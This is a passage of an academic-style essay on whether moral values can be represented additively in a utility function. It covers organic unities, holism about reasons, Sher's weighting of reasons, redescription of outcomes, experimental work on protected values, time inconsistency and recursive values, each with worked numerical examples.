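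Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, under some technical conditions, complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. The theorem requires at least three attributes (two require a different condition). If the range of possibilities is rich enough, the values are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. So we can test whether an agent's moral weights are fixed by checking whether her preferences are strongly separable, without first assuming that her values add up.

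Many moral concerns fail this test at first. In an exercise from the same chapter, you care about how much pleasure you and three friends have, and you prefer equality. You prefer (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), but (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Raising the fourth person's pleasure from 2 to 8 therefore makes things worse if the others are at 2 and better if they are at 8. Schwarz would presumably add equality to the list of things you care about. But the four levels of pleasure already determine whether they are equal, so we often can't change one person's pleasure and keep everything else on the list the same. Separability then rules out much less. The same goes for desert, which depends on virtue and happiness.

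Schwarz admits that the technical conditions may fail too. A commenter on his post discusses one of them, restricted solvability. It requires that if two worlds differ in one component and a third world's value lies between theirs, some replacement for that component gives exactly the third world's value. This may fail when a single component covers both how happy someone is and whether she deserves it. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values may fall into two ranges with a gap between them. The commenter suggests that considering a larger range of possibilities might fill the gap. Yes-or-no features have no intermediate values, so for them separability alone doesn't guarantee that the features' values sum to the world's value.

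An agent's utilities may not be additive even if her values are additive when she is certain of the outcome. Suppose she ranks outcomes by the number of promises she keeps, and keeping none has a utility of 0 and keeping one has a utility of 10. If she is indifferent between keeping one for certain and a 60% chance of keeping two (and otherwise none), keeping two has a utility of 10/0.6, or about 16.7, rather than the 20 that addition would give. A sum of moral weights in a utility function therefore has to fit her attitude to risk as well as her ranking of outcomes.

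### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

G. E. Moore warned in *Principia Ethica* (1903) against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes for which this is false organic unities. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness has little value by itself, but that awareness of a beautiful object has great value. Brown gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

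Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises a common way of testing whether a feature matters morally, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. A famous example comes from James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns him, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. Neither man seems to have acted worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

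According to Kagan, such arguments assume that a feature makes the same difference wherever it occurs. But killing might be worse than letting die by 30 except when the agent acts from malice, when the difference is 0. Killing one cousin and letting the other die would then be equally wrong, as Rachels says, but a doctor who kills a patient out of mercy would still do something worse by 30 than one who lets the patient die. Rachels could fairly ask why malice should cancel the difference, but he can't establish his conclusion from the one pair of cases.

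Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is more radical than Moore's view. Moore held that the parts keep their own values inside the whole, whereas Dancy thinks a feature's contribution can itself change. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But Dancy says that if I find out you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you. A feature can even switch from counting against an action to counting for it. Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, quotes an example from Henry Prakken in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but one jogger finds the combination so pleasant that it is a reason to go.

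Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, shows why assigning weights fails in such cases. A bomb goes off if and only if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains, who don't know about each other, are each trying to reach a different switch and flip it. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do. Keeling gives each villain a value of 1 if that villain gets through and −1 if not, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds the results. A negative total means we shouldn't panic, so w₁ + w₂ has to be negative for the case where both get through, and −w₁ − w₂ has to be negative for the case where neither does. No weights satisfy both conditions, because one sum is the negative of the other.

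Keeling doesn't think this case refutes the additive model. Its defenders can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that the villains' progress matters only because of this. He objects instead that the model can't represent both cases where we ought to act only if two factors both obtain and cases where we ought to act if at least one does. When only the first factor obtains, the total is w₁ − w₂, and when only the second does, it is the negative of that, w₂ − w₁. If both factors are required, both totals must be too low, which is possible only if both are 0 and 0 is not enough. If one factor is sufficient, both totals must be high enough, which is possible only if both are 0 and 0 is enough. The model can't treat a total of 0 in both ways.

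Keeling argues that no plausible revision of the model avoids this. However, the arithmetic works if absent features count as 0 and there is a fixed reason on the other side, as in Nair's main example. A cinema and a restaurant are across a bridge with a $25 toll, and neither alone is worth the toll, but together they are. This would be the case if each were worth $20. If the toll were $15, either would be enough. This reply requires such an opposing reason to exist whenever two factors are sufficient together but not alone.

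### Interaction terms

If the number of features is finite, we can write any holistic value as a sum by adding terms for combinations:

U(F) = sum of w(T) over all subsets T of F

F is the set of features that an act has, and w(T) is the extra contribution of having all the features in T together. We can find these weights by starting with the smallest sets. The weight of the empty set is the value of an act with none of the features, and the weight of a single feature is what it adds to that value. The weight of a pair is the pair's value minus the weights of its smaller subsets, and so on for larger sets. Each step has only one unknown, so there is always exactly one solution.

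Suppose that keeping a promise is worth 10, but nothing if the other person obtained it by fraud, and that fraud has no value of its own here. The weights are then:

- Promise: 10
- Fraud: 0
- Promise and fraud together: 0 − 10 − 0 = −10

The same method works for virtuous and vicious people. A vicious, unhappy person has neither virtue nor happiness and scores 2. Virtue adds 2, happiness subtracts 2, and having both adds a further 4, so a virtuous, happy person scores 2 + 2 − 2 + 4 = 6.

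So the holist and the defender of sums can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the sum explains anything. If only pairs of features interact, ten features need at most 10 + 45 = 55 weights, and someone who has learned these can calculate M for the other combinations. If larger groups can interact too, she may need 1,023 weights and a constant, as many numbers as there are combinations. She then has to know every verdict before she can find the weights, so the formula only restates verdicts she already has.

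We could also describe the promise obtained by fraud in other ways. Instead of giving the pair a weight of −10, we could treat "a promise honestly obtained" as a single feature worth 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* suggests another option. It distinguishes reasons from factors that matter only by affecting how much a reason weighs, including disablers, which stop something from being a reason, and attenuators, which weaken it. Fraud would then be a disabler, with no weight of its own. Dietrich and List's approach, which allows the relevant properties to differ between situations, suggests a similar description.

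All these descriptions assign the same utilities, so we can't determine from the agent's choices which is correct. But some are more helpful than others in new cases. Assigning −10 to the combination of promise and fraud has no implications for promises made under threat. If fraud disables a promise because a promise binds only someone who gave it freely and knew the relevant facts, then a threat disables it too. An additive model with a few well-chosen features can include this kind of explanation, and so can a holistic model that explains which features disable others.

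Oddie's method of choosing better features doesn't always succeed. In the promise case, one combination (promise without fraud) is worth 10 and the other three are worth 0. Suppose we describe the same four combinations with two other independent yes-or-no features, X and Y, and the valuable combination has both. X then adds nothing when Y is absent, but adds 10 when Y is present. A sum requires X to add the same amount either way, so we can represent the case only with an interaction term or by merging the two features into one.

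Brown considers it arbitrary to insist on independent features. If there are exactly five possibilities that differ in value, two or more independent features can't divide them up, because the number of combinations would be a product of smaller whole numbers, and five is prime.

### Whether the parts have values

Brown's own account of how value is composed starts from a mistake in the usual definition of additivity. That definition says the value of "X and Y" always equals the value of X plus the value of Y. But "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would have to be twice itself, and everything would have a value of 0. The definition fails because it counts whatever X and Y have in common twice.

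To avoid this, he allows only non-overlapping parts in the sum. A part of a proposition, in his sense, is anything it entails, so the smallest parts are propositions that rule out a single world. Suppose there are only three worlds, worth 10, 4 and 0. Being in the first world consists in not being in the second and not being in the third. To make the sums come out right, we need these values:

| Proposition | Value |
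|---|---|
| The first world is not actual | −3 |
| The second world is not actual | 3 |
| The third world is not actual | 7 |

The first world is then worth 3 + 7 = 10, the second −3 + 7 = 4, and the third −3 + 3 = 0. Brown proves that a solution exists for any finite number of worlds and any values. Additivity in this sense therefore does not constrain how good the worlds are, and is compatible with Kant's view.

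Nobody would give "the third world is not actual" as a reason for doing something. Brown accepts this, because he claims only that the sums exist. He finds it very implausible that they explain why the worlds have the values they do. In his view, the values of partial descriptions don't matter in practice. For example, whether you want it to be true that you either win the lottery or are killed depends on which would happen. Physical objects are different because their parts can exist alone. A painter who thinks that one quarter of a bad painting is good can cut it out and keep it, so the value of the quarter matters. Additivity is then a substantive claim, and often a false one, because a painting's effect may depend on the contrast between its two halves.

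Schwarz, in *On Brown on the composition of value*, replies that partial descriptions can have two legitimate kinds of value. One is Jeffrey's desirability, which averages the values of the ways a description could be true. Suppose there are three possible worlds, each worth 4. Jeffrey's average for "the first world is not actual" is then 4, but Brown's method assigns it 2, even though every way for it to be true is worth 4. The other kind is intrinsic value, which belongs only to the things an agent cares about for their own sake. We need it because we ordinarily judge an outcome by its pros and cons, not by valuing a whole world directly.

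Brown could still ask why we should take these features as basic rather than others that yield the same totals. Schwarz says he isn't sure how to respond, except that he doesn't think judgements about whole worlds are all we have to go on. That seems right for a moral term. People are often more confident that a lie counts against an act than about the act's overall value, and they use the first judgement to reach the second.

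### When two reasons add up

Nair approaches the problem through individual reasons. He asks what could give a reason a certain strength, and when the strengths of two reasons add up. They don't always add up, as when a film and a restaurant are both across a toll bridge but the film is at the same time as the restaurant's only sitting. Having both there is then no better a reason to pay the toll than having one.

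Probability theory can be used to work out when the strengths of reasons for belief add up. Nair measures how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H by the logarithm of the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Suppose you wonder whether a bird's feathers are white or black. You remember a documentary and a travel guide that said they are white, and each memory is three times as likely if they are white as if they are black. A friend remembers a textbook that said they are black, and this memory is five times as likely if they are black. The friend's memory is stronger evidence than either of yours alone, but yours together favour white by 3 × 3 = 9 to 5. Multiplying the ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. The strengths of two pieces of evidence add up if the two are probabilistically independent both if H is true and if H is false, which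 they aren't if, for example, the travel guide copied from the documentary.

The same measure doesn't work for reasons for action, because evidential support is symmetric. If E makes H more likely, then H makes E more likely. But my promise to help you is a reason to help you, while my helping you may not be a reason to have promised. One alternative is to treat a reason for an act as evidence that we ought to do it. Schwarz objects in *Nair on adding up reasons* that there can be good reasons for the second-best of three options even when it is clear that we ought to choose the best. He also suspects that this proposal would face the same problem as Lewis's Desire-as-Belief thesis. Nair therefore turns to decision theory and a model by the economist Itai Sher.

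### Weight as a change in expected value

Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, aims to connect the weighing of reasons with the maximisation of expected value. As Schwarz explains in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, the guiding idea is that a reason weighs as much as learning it would change the desirability of the act. This needs one correction. Learning that I will win the lottery raises the expected value of going for a coffee, because I would then be someone with a coffee and a fortune, but it is no reason to get one. Sher therefore compares the act A with an alternative B:

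w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B | R) − EV(A vs B)

Here EV(A vs B) is the expected difference in value between A and B. The fortune adds the same amount whether I get a coffee or stay in my office, so it cancels.

This definition also prevents double counting. In Sher's example, which Nair quotes, a patient learns that a treatment would prolong her life by at least one year, and that it would prolong it by at least two. Suppose she first thought it equally likely to add zero, one or two years, and that each year is worth 1. The expected advantage of treatment is then 1. It rises to 1.5 if she learns only that she would gain at least one year, and to 2 if she learns that she would gain at least two. The two reasons have weights of 0.5 and 1, but their combined weight is 1, not 1.5, because the second includes the first. Sher proves that weights add when neither reason affects the other's weight.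 Otherwise, we add the weight of one reason to the weight the other has once we know the first, which here gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The model leaves room for holism. Learning that I promised to turn up can be a strong reason to do so if I know nothing about how someone got the promise out of me. If I already know that they got it by fraud, learning that I promised may be no reason at all. The weight of the promise varies, although the values of the outcomes and the rule for calculating expectations stay the same.

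The main difficulty for Sher's account is that a fact counts less as a reason the more confident the agent already is that it holds. Suppose a good film would make crossing the bridge better by 20, and I think there is a probability p that one is showing. Learning that it is showing raises the expected advantage of crossing from 20p to 20, so the reason weighs 20 × (1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 10, and at p = 0.99 it is only 0.2. Sher answers that the relevant probabilities are "deliberative" ones, which needn't match the agent's real confidence. To make the wrongness of murder a strong reason against murdering someone, he has to set the deliberative probability that murder is wrong very close to zero.

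Schwarz finds this bizarre, because probabilities that we have to adjust until the weights come out right can't explain those weights. He adds that one consideration can change another's weight in Sher's sense merely by making it more or less probable. For example, learning that either murder is wrong or the next ten lottery draws will all produce the same number makes it more probable that murder is wrong. By Sher's formula, this should weaken that reason, but it clearly doesn't.

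Schwarz tentatively suggests another formula, which uses Jeffrey's desirability and doesn't need an alternative act:

w(R, A) = V(A and R) − V(A) − V(R)

If winning the lottery is worth 1,000, a coffee is worth 1, and having both is worth 1,001, then winning has no weight as a reason for the coffee. This is how the interaction term for two features is calculated when having neither is worth 0. On this account, R's being a reason for A consists in the two being worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Hunger is a reason to eat because hunger is bad and bread, which is usually of little value, is worth much more to a hungry person.

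But V measures news value, so the formula can wrongly count bad news as a reason. Suppose we learn that smoking is pleasant and doesn't cause cancer, but that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The link between smoking and cancer is then no reason against smoking, but the formula counts it as one because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. Schwarz thinks we could solve this by using a causal measure of value.

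## What keeps a moral term fixed and what shifts it

On Sher's account, a reason counts for less the more confident the agent already is of it, so its weight changes as she learns. An agent who plans by her moral weights needs them to be steadier. Her information, her options and the date will all change, and she has to know which of these changes should affect the weight she gives morality.

### Learning

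A doctor is considering giving a drug to an unconscious patient but isn't sure whether the patient agreed to it beforehand. Suppose giving the drug is worth 10 if he consented and −50 if he didn't, and withholding it is worth 0. If she is 90% confident that he consented, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so she gives it. If a nurse's remark lowers her confidence to 50%, the expected utility drops to −20 and she withholds it. She is indifferent when her confidence is 5/6, about 83%.

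Consent makes a difference of 60 both before and after the remark, which changed her credences but not the values of the fully described outcomes. (In theories that reject Invariance, news can move the zero of the scale, but the gap of 60 stays the same.) Someone who watched only what she did might wrongly conclude that she had started to care more about consent. If her utility function contained only a single number for "giving the drug", that number would have to change from 4 to −20, and her values would seem to have shifted.

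A moral term that records only a verdict is less steady than a sum of features. Suppose the patient did consent, the drug's benefit is 20, and giving the drug is wrong if and only if its side effects are worse than 20. If the moral term is the benefit minus the side effects, learning that the side effects are 21 rather than 19 lowers it from 1 to −1. If the term is −50 for a wrong act and 0 for any other, the same news lowers it from 0 to −50.

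Uncertainty smooths this out only if "wrong" means wrong in light of all the facts. The expected penalty is then 50 times her credence that the side effects are above 20, which can change gradually. But Schwarz distinguishes what is better in light of all the facts from what is better in light of the agent's information, and a verdict could depend on the information. Suppose the doctor who is unsure about consent also incurs a penalty of 50 for doing what is wrong given her evidence. At 84% confidence, the drug is worth 0.4 and there is no penalty. At 83% it is worth −0.2, and the penalty lowers this to −50.2. If a drug company also offers her a reward worth 10, she accepts it at 84% and refuses it at 83%. Without the penalty, she would accept it at both.

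### Changes of moral opinion

Now suppose the doctor learns nothing about the patient but comes to think treating people without their consent is less serious than she used to believe, so she weights it at −20 instead of −50. At 50% confidence in his consent, the value of giving the drug rises from −20 to −5. Conditionalisation can't produce this change, because it alters her credences but not the value of any possibility. In decision-theoretic terms, she has simply acquired a different utility function.

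We can treat the change as learning only if we include moral hypotheses among the possibilities, as Bradley and List do when they pair non-evaluative facts with evaluative ones. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.7 that treatment without consent is worth −50 and 0.3 that it is worth −20, so its expected value is −41. If a colleague's argument reverses these credences, the expected value rises to −29, but the value of each combination of facts and moral hypothesis stays the same. How far the argument moves her depends on how robust her judgement was. Some changes of opinion still don't fit this model. She can't have had a credence in a view that had never occurred to her, and if she stops caring about consent because she is exhausted, she hasn't learned anything.

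If the doctor can foresee a change in her own moral opinions, her moral term could apply either the code she accepts now or the one she would accept in the outcome. Schwarz illustrates a similar choice with a world where eating doughnuts is illegal and everyone approves of torturing animals for fun. Norman, who lives there, eats doughnuts while torturing his kittens. Eating the doughnuts breaks his world's laws but not ours, and torturing the kittens violates our moral code but not the one people accept in his world.

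Suppose hypnosis would stop a doctor from caring about consent. If she judges her future actions by the moral code she would accept afterwards, treating patients without consent won't count against her, so she has a reason to be hypnotised. She can avoid this result by applying her present code to every future, including those in which she has abandoned it. But if she is certain of that code, she also has a reason to avoid good arguments against it, because they might lead her to do what she now considers wrong. This reason is weaker if she has some credence in the more lenient view, since a good argument may help her find out which view is correct.

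### The polite guest

A guest who is offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. If only the small and medium slices are offered, she takes the small one, because she thinks it rude to take the largest. The economist Amartya Sen uses this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

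If utility depends only on which slice she gets, no utility function fits her choices. The first requires the medium slice to be worth more than the small one, and the second requires the opposite. This is a failure of contraction consistency. But suppose the slices are worth 2, 5 and 9 to her, and taking the largest slice on offer carries a penalty of 6:

| On offer | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
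| All three slices | 2 | 5 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Small and medium only | 2 | 5 − 6 = −1 | |

She now maximises utility in both cases, with the same weight on politeness. Removing the large slice only changes which slice the penalty applies to.

This also predicts choices she hasn't made yet. Between a small slice and a large one, she should be rude and take the large one, which is worth 3 after the penalty, against 2 for the small one. Between a medium slice and a large one, she should take the medium one. If she takes the large one instead, her penalty must be below 4, but her original choice of the medium slice from all three requires a penalty above 4, so no constant penalty would fit her behaviour.

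Sen also describes someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. The second invitation gives her information about how he lives, and this frightens her. Like the doctor, she has changed her credences. As long as the outcomes specify what sort of person she is visiting, their values needn't depend on what he offers.

### When redescribing the outcomes helps

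Redescribing an outcome, here by adding "she took the largest slice", is a common way to defend decision theory against apparent counterexamples. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that it often saves the axioms only trivially. Once we distinguish "the medium slice when it is the largest" from "the medium slice when a larger one is available", the medium slice is no longer the same option in the guest's two choices, so she satisfies contraction consistency only because it no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a defence in which the axiom, together with the new description, implies the choice that seemed to refute it.

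Baccelli and Mongin look for a solution in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008). There, a norm specifies which options are forbidden in each set, and the agent chooses from the rest. Contraction consistency then applies only to options that the norm permits. The medium slice is permitted when there is a larger one and forbidden when there isn't, so the condition again doesn't rule out the guest's choice. Baccelli and Mongin consider it an advantage that the model belongs to a developed theory of choice, but the solution is still trivial.

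For a moral weight, it matters more that the two representations can predict different choices in new cases. If the norm works like an option filter, the guest never takes the larger of two slices, but if it is a penalty of 6, she takes the large slice over the small one. Her choice would help us decide between the two representations.

A redescription can also be incomplete. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, someone prefers 100 million francs for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But she also prefers a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. No utilities for amounts of money fit both preferences. The usual redescription makes winning nothing worse in the first gamble, because she would regret having turned down a certain 100 million. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's complaint that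 "no longer is zero the same as zero". They add that if regret matters, it must also count when she takes the certain 100 million and then learns that the gamble would have paid 500 million. Whether the redescription still works depends on how strong each regret is. Similarly, anyone who adds guilt to one outcome must also add it wherever else the agent would feel guilty.

Some philosophers try to limit which redescriptions are allowed. John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Following James Dreier, Baccelli and Mongin reply that a feature that *could* justify a preference may not be what moved the agent. If the guest took the small slice by mistake, her choice doesn't become consistent because politeness would have been a good reason for it. They think it is better to distinguish outcomes when the agent herself prefers one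 to the other, although it can be hard to find out whether she does.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any substantive limit. Suppose someone irrationally prefers one outcome to another and acts on that preference. On Broome's proposal, her utility function can't distinguish the two, so she violates expected utility theory, although she did exactly what she should have done given her desires. Schwarz would say her choice was fine and her desire irrational. He accepts that the theory then rules out no behaviour by itself. In his view, the dispute is largely verbal, because economists want to predict what consumers will buy, whereas philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are.

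Schwarz's defence works for utility in general, but the claim that the guest has a moral weight of 6 is more specific. Redescription supports this claim if we can identify the new feature without looking at her choice, and if the same penalty fits when the feature occurs elsewhere. For example, anyone can check which slice is the largest without seeing what she chooses. If the new feature is only "chosen from this plate", with its own value for every plate, no choice could show that the weight is wrong.

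### Wording and attention

Moral judgements can shift even when the options and the facts stay the same. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (Baron, 2025) describes an experiment on taxes by Baron and Edward McCaffery. A couple with an income of $25,000 paid $3,000 if they had two children and $4,000 if they had none. A couple with an income of $100,000 paid $30,000 with two children and $33,000 with none. When the researchers called the difference a surcharge for having no children, most participants thought it was too high for the poorer couple and too low for the richer one. When the researchers called it a bonus for having children, participants thought it was too low for the poorer couple and too high for the richer one.

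No values for the amounts paid fit both judgements, because one requires a smaller difference for poorer couples and the other a larger one. We could restore consistency by treating a surcharge and a lost bonus as different outcomes, but few people would insist that the name of a payment makes it fair, whereas the guest would presumably defend her distinction if someone pointed it out. On the motivational reading of utility, the wording may be part of what moves people, but on the normative reading there is no reason to include it.

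Bartels's (2007) dissertation, *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, compared the effect of wording with the effect of the number of lives at stake. It used 14 dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. In the standard version, harming that person saved five more lives than doing nothing. A "catastrophe" version raised the number to 19, and a "vivid" version kept it at five but added a sentence or two about the harm. On average, participants chose to harm the one person 45% of the time in the standard version, 54% in the catastrophe version and 37% in the vivid version. The extra description therefore made almost as much difference as 14 more lives. Some of the added detail may have been morally relevant, though, since in several dilemmas it included the victim begging not to die.

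Research on *protected values*, which people say they won't trade for any benefit, bears more directly on how fixed a moral weight is. Earlier experiments suggested that people with these values pay little attention to quantities. *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) tested whether this depended on how researchers asked the question.

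Bartels and Medin gave 74 undergraduates three scenarios. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but kill some other species downstream. The others involved sending food to a larger refugee camp and giving up a small forest to save a larger one. Half of the participants read that opening the dam would kill two species, then said whether they would open it and the most extinctions they would accept. The other half answered yes or no for 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions. Bartels and Medin divided the highest number each person accepted by the number that would be lost by doing nothing. Afterwards, they asked participants whether causing such harm was "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits", and counted anyone who agreed as having a protected value.

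The average thresholds, which the dissertation also reports, were as follows:

| Scenario | Single question, no protected value | Single question, protected value | Series of questions, no protected value | Series of questions, protected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Forest | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| River | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

People with protected values accepted less harm than other people when asked the single question, but more when asked the series of questions. The differences were statistically significant for the forest and the river but not for the refugees, where most participants had a protected value. People with more of the three relevant protected values had lower average thresholds with the single question (a correlation of −0.57) and higher ones with the series (0.38). Protected values on unrelated subjects, such as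 imprisoning people for their political views, did not correlate significantly with the thresholds in either format.

Suppose we use the river thresholds to estimate how much worse it is to cause an extinction than to allow one. A threshold of 0.34 implies that causing one counts about three times as much, and 0.66 implies about one and a half times. People who hold the same protected value would therefore seem to have quite different moral weights, depending on the questionnaire.

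Bartels and Medin suggest that the underlying values may be constant and that the questions direct attention to different parts of them. The single question draws attention to whether one should do any harm at all, while the series suggests that some trade is expected and draws attention to the overall result. They compare this to someone who may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, if she does decide to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for it. They acknowledge that they still need independent evidence for this explanation.

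The study was small, and different people answered the two kinds of question. A high threshold also isn't quite the same as sensitivity to quantity because, as Baron pointed out to the researchers, someone who says yes at every level may just prefer acting to not acting. Each scenario also traded a protected good for more of the same good. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have found that people tolerate trades between sacred values much better than trades of a sacred value for money, so we can't infer that these participants would have traded the fish for money.

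Comparing options side by side had a similar effect in later work. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked people to rate policies that did some harm to prevent a greater harm, and policies that let the greater harm happen. When participants judged a policy by itself, their moral rules affected how much they approved of doing harm. When they judged both policies together, their ratings depended on the total amount of harm but not on whether it was done or allowed. In the dissertation's version, people with a protected value about children rated the harmful policy 2.2 out of 8 on average by itself and 5.2 next to the alternative. In a scenario about jobs, the average was 4.8 both times.

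### Time

Protected values may not last very long either. Bartels mentions a study in which participants answered the same 23 questions about protected values twice in one academic term. The average correlation between the two answers to a question was only 0.35. Bartels takes this as a reason against using a single question to measure whether someone has a protected value, so some of the instability may come from the measure.

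Even someone whose moral opinions never change can fail to carry out her plans if she gives extra weight to what she does now. As the case of Alice and the blackmailer showed, this extra weight can stop her from committing one wrong today to avoid two later. But suppose Clara is planning a surprise party for a friend that is worth 100 to her. If she tells him one lie on Tuesday, he will suspect nothing. Otherwise she will have to tell him two on Friday. A lie counts −30 when she is about to tell it and −10 at any other time.

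On Monday, she compares −10 for one lie on Tuesday with −20 for two lies on Friday, and plans to lie on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, that lie counts −30 and the later ones still count −20, so she puts it off. On Friday, the two lies count −60, but the party is worth more than that, so she tells both. On Monday, she would have given up anything worth less than 10 to make sure she kept to her plan.

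The problem comes from the sudden increase in the penalty when an act becomes present. If the penalty shrank by the same percentage for each day of delay, the ratio between one lie on Tuesday and two on Friday would be the same on Monday and Tuesday, and Clara would stick to her plan. She would also stick to it if every lie always counted −10, but she would then have no constraint against telling one lie to avoid two. To keep both the constraint and the plan, she could give a fixed penalty of 30 to any lie told to avoid lying later. On both Monday and Tuesday, lying on Tuesday would then count −30 and waiting −20, so she would plan to wait and would still want to on Tuesday.

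Sequences of choices also raise the question of when a moral value occurs. Schwarz describes a model of them in which the agent receives some utility at each stage and the total is the sum. A chess player, for example, might value a surprising move along the way as well as the win. If Clara promises on Monday to visit a friend on Wednesday and then doesn't, Wednesday by itself contains only an evening at home. The sum includes the broken promise only if the description of Wednesday mentions Monday's promise. We must also decide whether the breach counts once or every day until she makes amends. If it counts every day, she has a reason to make amends quickly.

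### Values that include each other

A moral term can also shift because of what other people do. In *Recursive Values*, Schwarz imagines a weighted list of how people should behave, including not killing and helping friends in need, from which we could calculate how good each possible life is. He asks whether the list should also include a rule to maximise the goodness in the world, as the list defines "goodness". Such a rule would explain why it seems good to persuade other people to give to charity, and to get them to persuade others in turn. It would also explain why we may shoot a suicide bomber on her way to kill many people.

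My goodness would then depend partly on yours, and yours on mine. Schwarz doesn't give a formula, but a simple model illustrates the difficulty. Let x be how good my life is apart from this rule, and y the same for yours. Suppose each of us counts the other's *total* goodness with a weight of r. (This is cruder than Schwarz's rule, because I get credit for your goodness even if I did nothing to improve it.) My total v and your total w are then

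v = x + r × w  
w = y + r × v

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

v = (x + r × y) / (1 − r²)

If x and y are both 10 and r is 0.5, each of us has a total of 15/0.75 = 20. We can also reach 20 in steps. I add half of your 10 to my 10 to get 15, and you do the same. Then I add half of your 15 to my original 10 to get 17.5, and so on towards 20. As r approaches 1, the totals grow without limit. At r = 1, each total would have to be 10 more than the other, which is impossible. At r = 2, the formula gives −10 for both of us, although everything we did was good.

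Small changes also have larger effects as r gets closer to 1. If I tell a lie that lowers x by 3, my total falls by 4 when r = 0.5, but by almost 16 when r = 0.9, because my lie also lowers your total, which lowers mine again.

Schwarz himself worries about the case of killing someone to prevent her from killing someone else. This seems acceptable to him, but there is one killing either way, so under the rule, preventing hers can't make up for the evil of killing her. The model gives the same result. If a killing counts −30 and r = 0.5, killing her changes my total by (−30 + 0.5 × 30)/0.75 = −20. If she would otherwise have killed three people, the change is (−30 + 0.5 × 90)/0.75 = 20, so I should kill her. But the numbers would be the same if I had to kill an innocent bus driver to stop her. Schwarz accepts that whether this is permissible depends on the weights. In reply to a commenter,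 he suggests that killing someone who is about to kill could count as less bad. At −10, killing her to save one person would raise my total by about 6.7.

If everyone counts everyone else's total, the weight r multiplied by the number of other people must be less than 1, so r has to be smaller when there are more people. A weight of 0.5 already fails with three. The list could instead require each of us to promote only what others do under its other rules. The totals would then always be finite, but if I made you into someone who improves other people, only the improvements themselves would count.
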